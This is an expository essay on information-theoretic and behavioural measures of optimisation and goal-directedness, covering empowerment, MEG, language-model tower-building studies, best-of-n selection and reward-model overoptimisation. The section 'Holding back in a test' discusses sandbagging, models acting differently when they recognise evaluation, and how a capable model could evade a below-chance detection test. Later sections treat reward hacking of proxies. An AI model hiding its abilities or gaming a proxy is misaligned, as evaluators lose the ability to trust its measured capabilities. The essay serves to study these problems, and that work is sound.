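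The limit applies even when small causes have enormous effects. A few lines of code sent to a distant server might start a superintelligent AI that reorganises the world. Wentworth accepted that this would count as a fairly small amount of optimisation by the sender, because random typing has some chance of producing the same lines. He added that the sender couldn't choose the AI's target without sending more bits. Even if the AI steers the world very precisely, the measure counts only the difference between sending that code and sending something random as the sender's optimisation.

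### Empowerment: control without a goal

Empowerment is the measure that gave 7 bits to an arm that could reach seven switches. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what its sensors read some number of steps later:

Empowerment = max I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ),

where the maximum is over all ways of choosing the n actions. If several actions lead to the same sensor reading, they count as one option.

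The definition counts only effects that the agent can perceive. If you can make a particular neuron fire but never perceive the result, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even though a neurosurgeon might notice it. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure that an animal could use to tell good situations from bad ones without a separate rule for each. They compared empowerment to mobility in the board game Othello, where having more available moves is usually an advantage. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open.

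Wentworth's measure and empowerment both measure the most information that can pass from an agent to the world, but empowerment doesn't depend on the agent's goal or its actual behaviour. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes measuring empowerment by removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. A grandmaster and a beginner in the same chess position therefore have the same empowerment, if they perceive the board equally well.

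In the basic version, the agent chooses its actions blindly. Klyubin and colleagues also define a version in which the agent and whoever reads the sensors have some information about the situation, called the context. Knowing the context never lowers empowerment, because one can always ignore it. In the exclusive-or example, knowing it raises empowerment from 0 bits to 1.

A recent paper connects empowerment to goals. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider a robot that helps a person without knowing which of several goals the person has. They call the mutual information between the person's goal and the resulting sequence of states "goal revelation". It resembles Wentworth's measure, except that it uses the person's actual way of pursuing each goal instead of the most revealing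 one. They prove that

minimum implied by success ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment.

The first quantity is a lower bound calculated from how reliably the person would attain each goal. If outcomes usually match goals, they must also reveal them, and they can't reveal goals unless the person's actions make a difference. (The version of empowerment used here lets the person react to events and counts the whole sequence of states.)

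The converse does not hold, because high empowerment does not guarantee that a person can reach their goals. In one of the paper's examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The robot can give them either a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals or controls that lead to the goals. With the board, the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone at each step, so they have eight options per step and 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. The useful controls give only 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the board, and the person could never attain any goal.

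Maximising goal revelation can fail too. Suppose there are two goals, and an interface delivers the one the person wants 90 per cent of the time and otherwise fails in a way unrelated to the goal. The outcome reveals 0.9 bits. If the wires are swapped so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits, because an observer can work out the goal just as well, but the person never gets what they want. Wentworth's measure has the same problem. The agent that trusts the panel's upside-down labels gets every setting exactly wrong, yet its results reveal all 10 bits of its goal.

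These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 50,000 random situations with neither irrelevant options nor swapped wires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation 0.497 bits. The two measures were strongly correlated, but in groups of 50 situations, the same situation scored highest on both only 58 per cent of the time.

### From predictable outcomes to wanted ones

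Touchette and Lloyd's entropy reduction doesn't depend on a goal either. A gauge that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right. Someone who wants a switch on but trusts a gauge that always misreports its state will leave it off every time. This still removes a full bit of entropy, the most the theorem allows. Touchette and Lloyd describe limiting entropy as only a prerequisite for control, and note that other applications may need other criteria, such as closeness to a target distribution.

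A 2026 version of the theorem uses a criterion of this kind. To see why this helps, suppose it rains half the time, and an agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella when it is raining or without one when it is dry. An agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time must have at least 0.92 bits of information about the weather, because one could guess the weather from whether it took an umbrella and be wrong at most 1 per cent of the time. The original theorem can't show that the agent knows anything, because a blind agent that always stays at home always fails. That makes the result perfectly predictable, so ΔH_blind is already a full bit.

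The newer version compares agents by how far their results are from the goal. For an agent that always succeeds, it gives

I(X; A) ≥ L_blind.

L_blind is based on the negative base-2 logarithm of a blind policy's chance of success in each initial state, averaged over the states. It is the lowest such average that any blind policy can achieve. Always staying at home no longer helps, because its chance of success is zero. The best blind policy tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and succeeds half the time in either weather. L_blind is therefore 1 bit, and an agent that never fails must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. For agents that sometimes fail, the general inequality has a correction term that weakens the result.

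This version also makes the blind term easier to calculate, because it uses the actual distribution of initial states instead of a maximum over all possible distributions. The proof compares the agent with a blind copy that takes each action as often as the agent does overall, but ignores the state. The less the agent's actions depend on the state, the more often the copy will happen to take the right action.

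Even the right amount of information doesn't show that an agent has a model of the world. In the string game, a player who sees all five bits could enter the opposite of the computer's string. The action would carry 5 bits about the initial state, but it would never match and would remove no entropy, because the player doesn't know how to use what they see. One open problem listed in *Proof Explained* is to find a similar theorem about knowledge of how a system works, not just of its current state.

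Restricting an agent's actions is one way to look for such knowledge. Suppose an agent reliably solves a Rubik's cube, and we then forbid it to turn one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn, so an agent that understands the cube should still be able to solve it in at most three times as many moves. If the agent gets stuck, the failure points to a gap in its knowledge of the cube, since the cube can still be solved without the forbidden move.

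## Telling a weak optimiser from one that is not trying

Suppose a fair coin sets a single switch every evening, and three agents each have the job of leaving it on. The first relies on the faulty gauge that is right three times in four, and always follows it. The second sees the switch perfectly, but the switch is stuck half the time. The third can see the switch and move it freely, but makes an effort on only half the evenings.

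On three evenings in four, all three agents leave the switch on. One lacks ability, one lacks opportunity and one is half-hearted, but their results have the same distribution, so a measure that uses only results must give them the same score. To tell them apart, you have to change something. Replacing the faulty gauge helps only the agent that relied on it, oiling the stuck switch helps only the agent that has to use it, and offering a bonus might help only the half-hearted agent.

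People who test AI models make a similar distinction. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) separates capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to choose. A model that can't do a dangerous task raises a different concern from one that could but hasn't tried.

### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG uses the choices an agent makes in each situation and their consequences.

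In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can smell which side the cheese is on, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Calculating MEG begins with a candidate utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The next step is to predict how an agent with that goal would behave at each level of competence, measured by expected utility. For each level, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves exactly that expected utility, so the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence.

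For a single decision, this policy is the Boltzmann optimiser from the first section, applied to a random choice of action. It weights each action by exp(β × its expected utility), so a larger β makes it choose better actions more often, and a negative β makes it choose worse actions more often than better ones.

The next step is to adjust β until the policy predicts the mouse as well as possible. That happens at β = ln 2, or about 0.69, where going towards the cheese gets a weight of 2 and going away gets ½, which gives a probability of 2/2.5 = 0.8. The score is how much better this policy predicts the behaviour than random choice does:

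MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(D | what the agent observes) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the agent's actual policy, π_β is the fitted one, the sum runs over the agent's decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at each. For the mouse, the fitted policy's average log-probability is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, and random choice gives −1. The mouse therefore scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 1 bit. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn these figures into 0.19 and 0.69.)

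MEG can tell the half-hearted agent at the switch from the agents with the faulty gauge and the stuck switch. Those two each score a full bit, because they always make the best choice given what they see. The half-hearted agent makes the right choice three times in four and scores 0.19 bits. But this works only if whoever builds the model knows about the gauge. If they assume that the agent with the faulty gauge can see the switch itself, that agent also scores 0.19 bits.

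MEG also doesn't adjust for limits on an agent's reasoning. If an agent has to do a sum to find out which way the switch is set, and gets a quarter of its sums wrong, it too scores 0.19 bits, however hard it tries.

### Bounds, units and cheese behind glass

MEG is never negative, and its maximum is the sum of log n_D over all decisions, or one bit for each two-way choice. An agent reaches this maximum if it follows the only best policy. If several options are equally good, it can't reach the maximum, because knowing the goal isn't enough to predict which of them it will choose. For example, an agent that picks one of the panel's 1,024 settings and wants only to be in the top four scores 8 of a possible 10 bits if it always succeeds. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 8 bits for hitting that target if the baseline treats all settings as equally likely.

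Adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them by any number except zero doesn't change the score. Doubling every utility, for example, just halves the β that fits best. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utilities would raise the probability the model assigns to a perfect mouse's choice from 88 to 98 per cent, so the mouse would look more goal-directed only because the units had changed.

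The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. To distinguish the two, MacDermott and colleagues suggest attaching a minus sign to the score of behaviour that does worse than random choice. The unsigned score measures how unlikely it is that the performance, good or bad, is an accident.

If the cheese is behind glass, every policy gets the same expected utility, so the most random policy that does as well as the mouse is random choice. That policy can't predict the mouse's actions better than random choice does, so the mouse scores zero even if it scratches at the glass all day. A score of zero can therefore mean that the mouse had no opportunity to get the cheese, as well as that it wasn't pursuing it.

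Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. MEG is zero in this maze, which they take to mean that all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. It seems better to read MEG as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues describe it. The empty maze provides no evidence about the mouse's goals, and you would have to add cheese to get any.

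### A windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff along the top row. It gets +10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else, and 30% of the time the wind pushes it an extra square upwards.

In one experiment, the agents followed the best policy but took a random action some of the time. With 10 per cent random actions, MEG for the true goal was 2.4 nats. With 50 per cent it was 0.20, and with 70 per cent it was almost zero. The other experiment used only optimal policies but made the goal larger. This table gives the scores in nats for the true goal, and for whichever goal a neural network found to fit the behaviour best:

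| Goal squares | True goal | Best-fitting goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. The scores for the best-fitting goal stay high because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, so their behaviour fits a narrower goal than the one they had. In the top row, the search found a goal that fits worse than the true one, because it isn't guaranteed to find the best fit.

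MEG drops surprisingly steeply, from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one with 10 per cent random actions. This is probably because the fitted policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas these agents made random moves as often at the cliff's edge as anywhere else. If so, MEG depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes as well as how many.

The narrower goal in CliffWorld is a mild example of a general problem. Any agent that never varies its behaviour gets the maximum score if the candidate goal is to take exactly the actions it took. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals that concern variables they have chosen, such as where the agent ends up. But the score can be misleadingly low if the agent cares about a variable they left out.

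### Charging for a complicated goal

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), by Vanessa Kosoy, also discusses goals tailored to fit whatever an agent does, the problem Robin Hanson had raised with Yudkowsky. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued on such grounds that behaviour alone can't reveal what an agent wants. Kosoy disagrees, and has proposed a definition of goal-directed intelligence that makes contrived goals expensive. It resembles Yudkowsky's use of message length to infer preferences, and can be written as

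g(π) = max over U and ζ of [ min C(π′) − C(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ) ].

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π, given the goal U and the beliefs ζ. C is complexity, which includes the length of the shortest adequate program and a penalty for computing time and memory. The last term penalises beliefs that depart from ζ₀, a prior that favours simple hypotheses. On this definition, an agent is intelligent if matching its performance takes a much more complicated policy than one would expect from its goal and beliefs.

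Suppose a lamp lights only when 100 switches solve a puzzle, and the only way to solve it is to try one setting after another. Stating the goal and the beliefs takes 30 bits. A policy that always lights the lamp must either store the 100-bit answer or search for it. Searching also adds about 100 bits, because computing time is counted as the logarithm of the number of steps. Ignoring overheads, the policy scores 100 − 30 = 70 bits. If its supposed goal were to set the switches in that exact pattern, stating the goal would take 100 bits and the score would be zero.

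If the measure penalised only length, "whatever solves this puzzle" would be a short description of the answer, and the 70 bits would vanish. Kosoy at first thought the definition therefore needed a penalty for computation, but later found that it also works without one under a universal prior. This prior covers every computable hypothesis, and no program can calculate it, so "the best policy under this prior" doesn't describe a program that anyone could run.

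We get Yudkowsky's measure if we fix the goal and the beliefs, treat the policy itself as the outcome, and use a universal prior as the baseline. Each policy gets a baseline weight of about 2 to the power of minus its complexity. If the simplest policy that does well enough has a complexity of 100 bits, it contributes about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the total weight of adequate policies is at least that much and the optimisation power is at most about 100 bits. Kosoy regards the two measures as essentially the same in this case, apart from the penalty for the goal, but in 2023 still listed as an open problem whether such variants always agree to within a constant.

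Like MEG, the definition doesn't separate how capable an agent is from whether it is trying. A highly capable agent that never touches the switches has a very simple policy, so its score is close to zero.

Penalising complexity also doesn't determine which of several simple goals an agent has. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure, only an indication of how well a formal model fits a system. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise treats precise definitions of goals and beliefs as work still to be done. As with the choice of baseline, though, the score is a matter of fact once somebody has specified the goal and the situations. Moving the cheese can rule out some rival goals but never all of them.

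### What could the model have achieved?

The most direct attempt to separate ability from pursuit comes from Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result),

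where all three results are averages. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than random actions. A score above 1 would show that the researchers had underestimated what the model could do.

Suppose two models each have to build the tallest tower they can from two of five blocks, and a random pair averages 15 cm. Both build towers that average 16.5 cm. One estimates heights so badly that it could do no better, so its GD is 1.5/1.5 = 1. The other could have reached 17.5 cm, so its GD is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. In the previous sections' terms, GD is a gain in expected utility divided by a unit, but here the unit depends on the agent's own ability.

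Everitt and colleagues gave models three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of around 10 per cent of the block's height. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the exact heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
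- **Plan and execute:** choose two such towers and build them, while a fifth of the actions go wrong at random and a fifth of the updates include a distracting passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined:** do the same without being told the heights.

To estimate a model's ability, they tested each part of a task separately, such as measuring one block, listing possible arrangements or building a specified pair of towers. For the first task, they took the errors the model made when it only had to measure a block, added them at random to the true heights, and worked out which two blocks the model would have picked. They ran 10,000 simulations for each task and setting.

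The study tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, though they seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not. Three of its readings were above 10 cm, taller than any block could be, and it then built a poor pair of towers.

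Ability did not predict goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan them, so their goal-directedness scores were lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on the same task but scored very high, because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks.

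One rival explanation is that models get worse as a conversation gets longer. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the parts of a task one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves, so length wasn't the main cause. Another possibility is that models don't see how the parts fit together. Judging from the logs, they nearly always seemed to, although in three tasks they needed a reminder that their first idea might not be the best.

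The researchers also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers in the information-gathering task, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its measuring ability allowed. One could also ask models how motivated they are. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that these reports track another model's ratings of the quality and effort in the work. That doesn't separate ability from pursuit either, because a model might report more motivation for tasks it is good at.

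### Random choice is a lenient baseline

GD uses random actions as its baseline, and the choice of baseline greatly affects the scores. With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower averaging 15 cm, and the best possible average is 17.5 cm. Measuring each block once and stacking the two that seem tallest averages a little over 17 cm, so a model that could measure perfectly but never took a second reading would still score above 0.8. If the baseline used this single-measurement strategy instead, the same model would score 0.

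MEG has a similar weakness, because its baseline depends on which options somebody lists. If the list also includes eight other things the mouse can do, such as sleep or wash its whiskers, there are ten options instead of two, and a mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 3.3 bits instead of 1. The extra 2.3 bits come from not doing things it may never have been likely to do.

The two measures also differ when a system has no opportunity to optimise. A stone that can't move scores 0 on MEG. On GD, its best result and its random result are the same, so the formula divides zero by zero and the score is undefined.

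### Wrong beliefs and missed chances

An agent may also fail because it is wrong about where things are. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15, with the whole grid in view. Every move was optimal in open grids, but only 66.6 per cent were in the most maze-like ones.

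The researchers trained a small classifier to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a mistaken idea of its surroundings. The figure probably overstates how often this happened, because there are only four possible moves, so some wrong moves will fit a wrong map by chance, and the classifier also makes mistakes.

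A different test did suggest that the model sometimes stopped pursuing its goal. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers made the task easier by removing the door but leaving the key, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

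In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them, so lack of opportunity or ability was an unlikely explanation for not using them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In over 90 per cent of attempts on AppWorld, agents found documentation for a command that returned the whole answer, but they used the command in fewer than 7 per cent. The researchers attribute this to a lack of curiosity about unexpected information. But an agent that regarded using the planted solution as cheating would behave the same way, and would be pursuing a goal that the score does not measure.

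Newer models still stop looking too soon. *OdysseyArena* (2026) analysed 47 failures by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that the model had explored too little in 38 of them. *LifePlanner* (2026) found that agents planning trips and outings often decided before they had the evidence they needed, or ran out of permitted searches. Running out of searches is partly a lack of opportunity, and neither study measured what the agents could have done with more effort.

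### Holding back in a test

All these estimates of ability assume that the agent tries harder on the small tasks than on the large one. Suppose a model could build a 17.5 cm tower but deliberately measures badly in both the separate test and the main task, and so builds a 16.5 cm tower. The researchers would conclude that 16.5 cm was its limit and give it a perfect score of 1 for goal-directedness.

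Models can deliberately hide an ability in a test when instructed to, which is known as sandbagging. *Instrumental Choices* notes that leading models can also recognise when they are being evaluated, and may behave differently when they do. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried a method that psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 20 questions with two options each will get about ten right by guessing. Guessing would get all 20 wrong only about once in a million tests, so someone who does almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. MEG would also give this person a high score, since it treats consistent failure as evidence of a goal.

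The method didn't catch the small models in the study because, when told to do badly, they tended to favour an answer in a particular position instead of avoiding the right one. A more capable model could defeat the test by deliberately answering at random, which would give it the same score as if it didn't know the answers. Earlier work that the paper cites recovered hidden abilities by injecting noise into the model, which doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

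## Selection pressure on an imperfect target

In best-of-n, we know the optimiser's baseline, its options and the strength of its selection, which are usually all in doubt. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, and a scoring program keeps the one with the highest score. The model's ordinary responses are the baseline, and whoever runs the process chooses n. In this section, optimisation pressure means how strongly a process selects for a high score. Researchers usually measure it by n, or by the KL divergence of the selected responses from the model's ordinary ones.

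### Three counts of the same choice

Suppose n is 16. The simplest count uses only the number of options and gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

Another count is the average optimisation power of the result. Assume that no two responses tie. In nats, a single random draw scores more than s with probability e⁻ˢ, and best-of-16 keeps the highest of 16 such scores. To find its average, put the 16 scores in order. All of them exceed s with probability e⁻¹⁶ˢ, so the lowest averages 1/16 of a nat. Beyond that point, the other 15 behave like fresh draws, because an exponential distribution has no memory. The gap to the next score therefore averages 1/15, the one after that 1/14, and the last gap averages 1. The total is the sixteenth harmonic number:

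1/16 + 1/15 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 3.38 nats = 4.88 bits.

For the KL divergence, let x be the share of ordinary responses that score below a given response. For a random response, x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below x only if all n responses do, which has probability xⁿ, so its probability density is nxⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(nxⁿ⁻¹) for the selected response. The average of ln x is −1/n, which gives

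ln n − (n − 1)/n = 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats = 2.65 bits.

| Responses drawn | Counting options | Average optimisation power | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.16 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 4 | 4.88 | 2.65 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 10.83 | 8.56 |

The divergence is below 4 bits because the best of 16 responses misses the top sixteenth of the range 36 per cent of the time. A quantiliser, a process that here would always pick at random from the top sixteenth, would have a divergence of exactly 4 bits. Average optimisation power is above 4 bits because even a random draw gets a positive score. Once n is large, each doubling adds about one bit to all three counts, so the choice between them matters most when n is small.

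The counts also combine differently. Picking the best response from each of four groups of four, and then the best of the four winners, is the same as best-of-16. Counting options gives 2 bits for each round, which add up to the correct 4 bits for best-of-16. The average optimisation power of best-of-4 is 3.01 bits, so adding two rounds gives 6.01 bits, while the actual figure for best-of-16 is 4.88. The divergence of best-of-4 is 0.92 bits, so adding two rounds gives 1.84 bits, while the actual figure is 2.65.

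Many researchers treated the formula for the divergence as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. The formula is nearly exact if the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws. But if there are only two equally likely responses, neither the divergence nor the average optimisation power can exceed 1 bit, however large n is. Counting options still gives 4 bits for best-of-16, because it counts all 16 draws even though there are only two distinct responses to select from.

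### Estimating n from a result

We can also estimate n from a response's rank. If a response is at the edge of the top share u of ordinary responses, the likelihood of each n is n(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹, which is highest when n is close to 1/u. A response at the edge of the top 1/256 has an optimisation power of 8 bits, and is best explained as the best of about 256 random draws. Optimisation power is therefore roughly the base-2 logarithm of the number of random draws that best explains the result.

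One result is weak evidence about n. Best-of-13 gets into the top 1/256 about 5 per cent of the time, and best-of-765 misses it about 5 per cent of the time, so a result right at that threshold doesn't easily rule out either value of n. With 100 results from the same process, the standard error of the estimate falls to about 10 per cent of n.

The estimate also assumes that the process drew responses at random from the supposed baseline. Someone who works out a brilliant answer directly will look as if they had picked the best of a billion samples. If the baseline were a better model that wrote such answers half the time, the estimated n for the same answer would be only 1 or 2.

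### When the score is a proxy

True quality is hard to measure, so developers often use the score from a reward model as a proxy. A reward model is a neural network trained on people's comparisons of pairs of responses to predict which one they would prefer. Best-of-n can use its scores to choose among responses, and reinforcement learning can use them to adjust the language model.

Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution, and the proxy adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance. The best of 16 responses by true quality would average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The response with the highest proxy score would average only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, because on average half of its advantage in score is error. Choosing the best of six by true quality would do slightly better. Choosing among 16 options counts as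 4 bits of selection, so 4 bits of selection on the proxy achieve about as much as 2.5 bits on the goal.

This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional kind, as in the example above, selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. In the extremal kind, selection moves into a range where the usual relationship no longer holds, such as winds too strong for a gauge to measure properly. In the causal kind, acting on the proxy breaks its connection to the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks without improving their learning. The adversarial kind involves somebody with different aims. According to a story about colonial India, the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people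 bred cobras to collect it.

When errors are independent and normal, the regressional effect wastes some of the selection pressure but never makes true quality fall. If true quality falls as the proxy score rises, there must be another cause.

### Curves that rise and then fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such a fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements would have cost too much, they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs.

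As they increased the pressure, true quality rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true gain:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly they fade, and both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

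Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or damage. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. They therefore warned against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods, though bits of divergence are a useful scale within a single method.

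The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of true quality. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

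In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tried to prove a theorem that true quality can change direction at most once as n grows. It may keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

As stated, the theorem is too general. Suppose a response is good only if its proxy score is in the top 10 per cent but outside the top 1 per cent, or else in the top 0.01 per cent. Best-of-n then picks a good response 9 per cent of the time at n = 1, 71 per cent at n = 25, 10 per cent at n = 1,000 and almost always at n = 100,000, so the success rate changes direction twice. The theorem holds for best-of-n if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may be common, but nobody can confirm it without measuring true quality at very high proxy scores.

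In experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels corrupted. Where true quality rose and then fell as n, the number of responses to choose from, increased, they could find the n at which it peaked. Where a proxy conflicted with true quality throughout, the best choice was not to select.

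### How much the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on more comparisons gave better results, but they found no clean law for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They assume that true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, that the proxy learns from M comparisons, and that the divergence is at most K nats. The average true gain is then at most

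σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula takes the lower of two limits. Raising the average of a normal distribution by g standard deviations takes at least g²/2 nats of divergence, so K nats can raise it by at most √(2K) standard deviations. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about the quality of any others, so one can at most pick the best of those 2M, or of the relevant ones among them.

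More data raises the second limit very slowly. If every response is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. A hundred times as much data justifies only 4.6 more nats of divergence, or 6.6 bits. In the formula, K measures how hard the process selects, and M measures how much it has been able to learn about the target. A poor result alone would not separate the two. As with Touchette and Lloyd's controllers, only better information can raise one of the limits.

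To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, selected among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest true gain that each proxy reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

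A curve based on plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and did slightly better than the square root when random noise had changed a third of the labels. With clean labels, the square root was significantly better for the two larger proxies. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the square root.

The theory doesn't explain why true quality falls after its peak. If an ideal proxy scored each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, true quality would level off and never fall. The fall must come from the ways real reward models differ from this ideal.

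### Heavy tails and tiny divergences

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They proved a worst case in which some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence and no gain in true quality.

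Suppose the error in ordinary responses is independent of true quality and exceeds t with probability 1/t². A policy behaves normally most of the time, but with probability 10/t it gives a response whose error exceeds t. This adds more than 10 points to the average proxy score. If t is 10,000, the policy gives such a response once in 1,000 times, and the divergence is 0.015 bits. If t is a million, it does so once in 100,000 times, and the divergence falls to 0.0002 bits. Raising the probability from 10/t to 1,000,000/t would add more than a million points, and the divergence would still be negligible for a large enough t. Average true quality doesn't change, because responses with huge errors are, on average, as good as any others.

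If the error were light-tailed and exceeded t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same method would take about 14 bits at either threshold. Responses with such large errors would start out so rare that making them even slightly common would be a drastic change.

Average optimisation power reveals the problem no better than KL divergence does. The first heavy-tailed policy averages 1.47 bits when measured on the proxy's own ranking, compared with 1.44 bits for ordinary responses.

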